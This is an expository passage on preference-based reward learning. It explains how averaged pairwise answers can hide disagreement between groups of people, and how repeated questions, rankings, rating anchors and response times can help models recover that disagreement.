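Developers of language models usually combine answers from many people, whose weights may differ. Suppose half of all passengers like speed (a weight of 2) and half dislike it (a weight of −2). Drives A and B have the same clearance.

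| How much faster A is | Chance of A, those who like speed | Chance of A, those who dislike it | Overall | Chance of A if everyone is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 m/s | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |

The overall rate is 50% for any difference in speed, so no number of anonymous answers can distinguish the divided population from an indifferent one. In both cases the program estimates a weight of zero on speed. After 1,000 answers to the first question, the standard deviation of this weight is only about 0.06, although the estimate is wrong for every passenger in the divided population.

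Groups of unequal size have a detectable effect on the overall rates. If 60% of passengers like speed, the rates are 58% and 60%. The first implies a weight of 0.31 and the second a weight of 0.20, so no single weight fits both.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses a single question without assuming a logistic model. It shows that an even split between answers A and B could come from three different populations. In one, each person's answer changes at random from one occasion to the next. In another, half the people always choose A and half always choose B. In the third, nobody has a preference, and people pick at random because they have to choose.

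| | Random answers | Fixed camps | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same person gives different answers when asked twice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People who would choose "no preference" if they could | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An uneven split leaves much of the ambiguity in place. If 70% of people choose A, the share with no preference can be anywhere from 0% to 60%. At 60%, half of those without a preference pick A by chance, and the other 40% of the population all prefer A.

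The last two rows of the table suggest two checks that together distinguish all three populations. Asking the same people twice measures how much of the disagreement is stable, and offering a "no preference" answer measures how many people have no preference. A developer might then average out random answers, build separate rewards for groups that consistently disagree, and ask for more detail where people have no preference.

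Repeated answers must be independent, because random answers that people repeat from memory would look like a fixed opinion. People may also choose the extra answer option just to save effort. Even a stable difference in answers may come from different readings of the question rather than different values.

Reliable classification can also require a lot of data. The formulas of Saravanan and colleagues require about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 ordinary answers and 960 answers with the extra option for one question, at 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 from the cut-offs between the categories. These are worst-case guarantees. In their simulations, 512 ordinary answers per question, plus a few dozen repeated pairs and a few dozen answers with the extra option, were enough to choose the right response reliably. The researchers did not test the method on people.

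### Rankings of several options

Rankings can separate groups without repeated questions, because each ranking contains several linked answers from one person. Suppose people rank a slow, a medium and a fast drive. In a divided population with reliable answers, half the people rank the drives from fast to slow and half from slow to fast. In an indifferent population, all six orders are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair of drives, but their rankings differ.

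*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* uses this idea to learn several sets of reward weights, together with the share of answers that come from each. It models a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice follows the logistic model extended to several options. With K options per ranking, unlimited data determine the rewards of M groups, except in rare special cases, if

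M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, so six options are enough for two groups, and eight are enough for six groups. Each group's rewards can still be determined only up to an added constant.

In simulations with two groups, a program that assumed a single reward hardly improved during 15 rankings of six options, while the error of a program that allowed two rewards fell. The researchers then asked 24 people to rank videos of a simulated spacecraft. For each ranking, they told people to favour either soft landings or long flights, but didn't give the program that information. When the program chose questions by information gain, it needed 9 or 10 rankings to match the accuracy it reached with 15 rankings on random questions. In a second study, 26 people worked in pairs to teach a robot arm where to put a banana, and choosing questions by information gain reduced the number of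 rankings needed by about 10%. These comparisons test ways of choosing questions, so they don't show how much better rankings are than pairwise answers.

The method assumes that the designer knows how many groups there are and that each ranking reflects a single reward. The researchers suggest trying several numbers of groups to see which fits best. People must also rank six videos consistently, which takes longer than comparing two and may strain their attention.

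### Rating anchors

Another approach models disagreement as a spread around each response's average reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that judgements of a response follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and standard deviation depend on the response. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all choice probabilities unchanged.

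Their remedy is to also ask whether each response meets two fixed standards, called anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good". The share of people who say yes shows how many standard deviations the mean lies above or below each anchor. Two anchors at known points on the reward scale, such as 0 and 1, therefore give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

| | Acceptable | Good | Mean | Standard deviation |
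|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Drive B | 84% | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People comparing these drives would split evenly between them. The ratings show that people disagree much more about drive A, but not whether this is because stable groups hold different views or because individuals change their minds. The method assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good" and that ratings and comparisons reflect the same judgement. If people's standards differ, the program wrongly counts part of that difference as disagreement about the drives.

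Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which people or language models had given split votes. When trained on MultiPref, the three versions with anchors reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for the logistic model and 73.2% for the Gaussian model without anchors. On a second benchmark, at least two of the three anchored versions did slightly worse than the logistic model.

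The anchor labels in these tests came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so they added information about quality that the models without anchors did not have. The results do not show how much of the gain came from separating the mean from the spread, or whether ratings from people would work as well.

### New people and response times

A reward model trained on one set of people may fail on someone new. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies transformers (the neural networks behind language models) that read a new person's comparisons and predict the next answer without further training. It concludes that an unfamiliar person's reward cannot be learned from choices between two options, "even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data".

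Their theorem covers only a network with one simplified layer, which counts each answer as +1 or −1, multiplies it by ψ and averages the results. A fixed matrix then converts this average into estimated weights. The average rises more and more slowly as the weights grow, so no fixed matrix gives the right weights for everyone.

Suppose speed is the only feature and ψ is always 1. People with a weight of 1 give an average answer of 0.46, so a network trained on them learns to estimate the weight by multiplying the average answer by about 2.2. A new person with a weight of 4 gives an average answer of 0.96. The network estimates a weight of 2.1 and predicts that this person picks the faster drive 89% of the time, but the true rate is 98%.

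The answers still contain the missing information. Logistic regression uses the curve instead of a fixed multiplier, so it would convert 0.96 back into a weight of 4. If β is known, the spanning condition implies that unlimited logistic answers to varied questions determine anyone's weights. The theorem therefore shows a limit of this type of network rather than of comparisons. Larger networks may have a similar problem in practice. In simulations, the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model, fell from 92.5% for people like those in its training data to 69.4% for people unlike them.

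Sun and colleagues propose using response times as well as answers. They use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence fluctuates randomly but builds up at an average rate equal to the reward difference until it reaches one of two limits. Large differences lead to quick, consistent choices. Under this model, the average answer divided by the average time is proportional to the reward difference, so a fixed matrix is enough. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar simulated people rose to 87.5%.

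Another experiment tested GPT-2 on 42 people's choices between foods. After 16 example choices from people outside the training data, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. The method assumes that response times mainly reflect the decision itself. This may hold for two pictures of food, but people comparing two long texts spend much of their time reading. The theory also averages the answers and times of many people with the same weights.

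Xing suggests that response times could also help distinguish a near tie from a difference that people overlooked. In data from 25 people who compared the angles of tilted bars, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The response time for a single answer gave a little information about the size of the difference, while the answer itself gave almost none.

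However, that experiment did not hide any differences. If inattention slows the build-up of evidence, the drift-diffusion model's predictions depend only on attention multiplied by the reward difference, so an overlooked difference produces the same answers and response times as a near tie. A researcher could test for an overlooked difference by pointing out the feature and asking again, since answers about a true near tie should stay close to evenly split.
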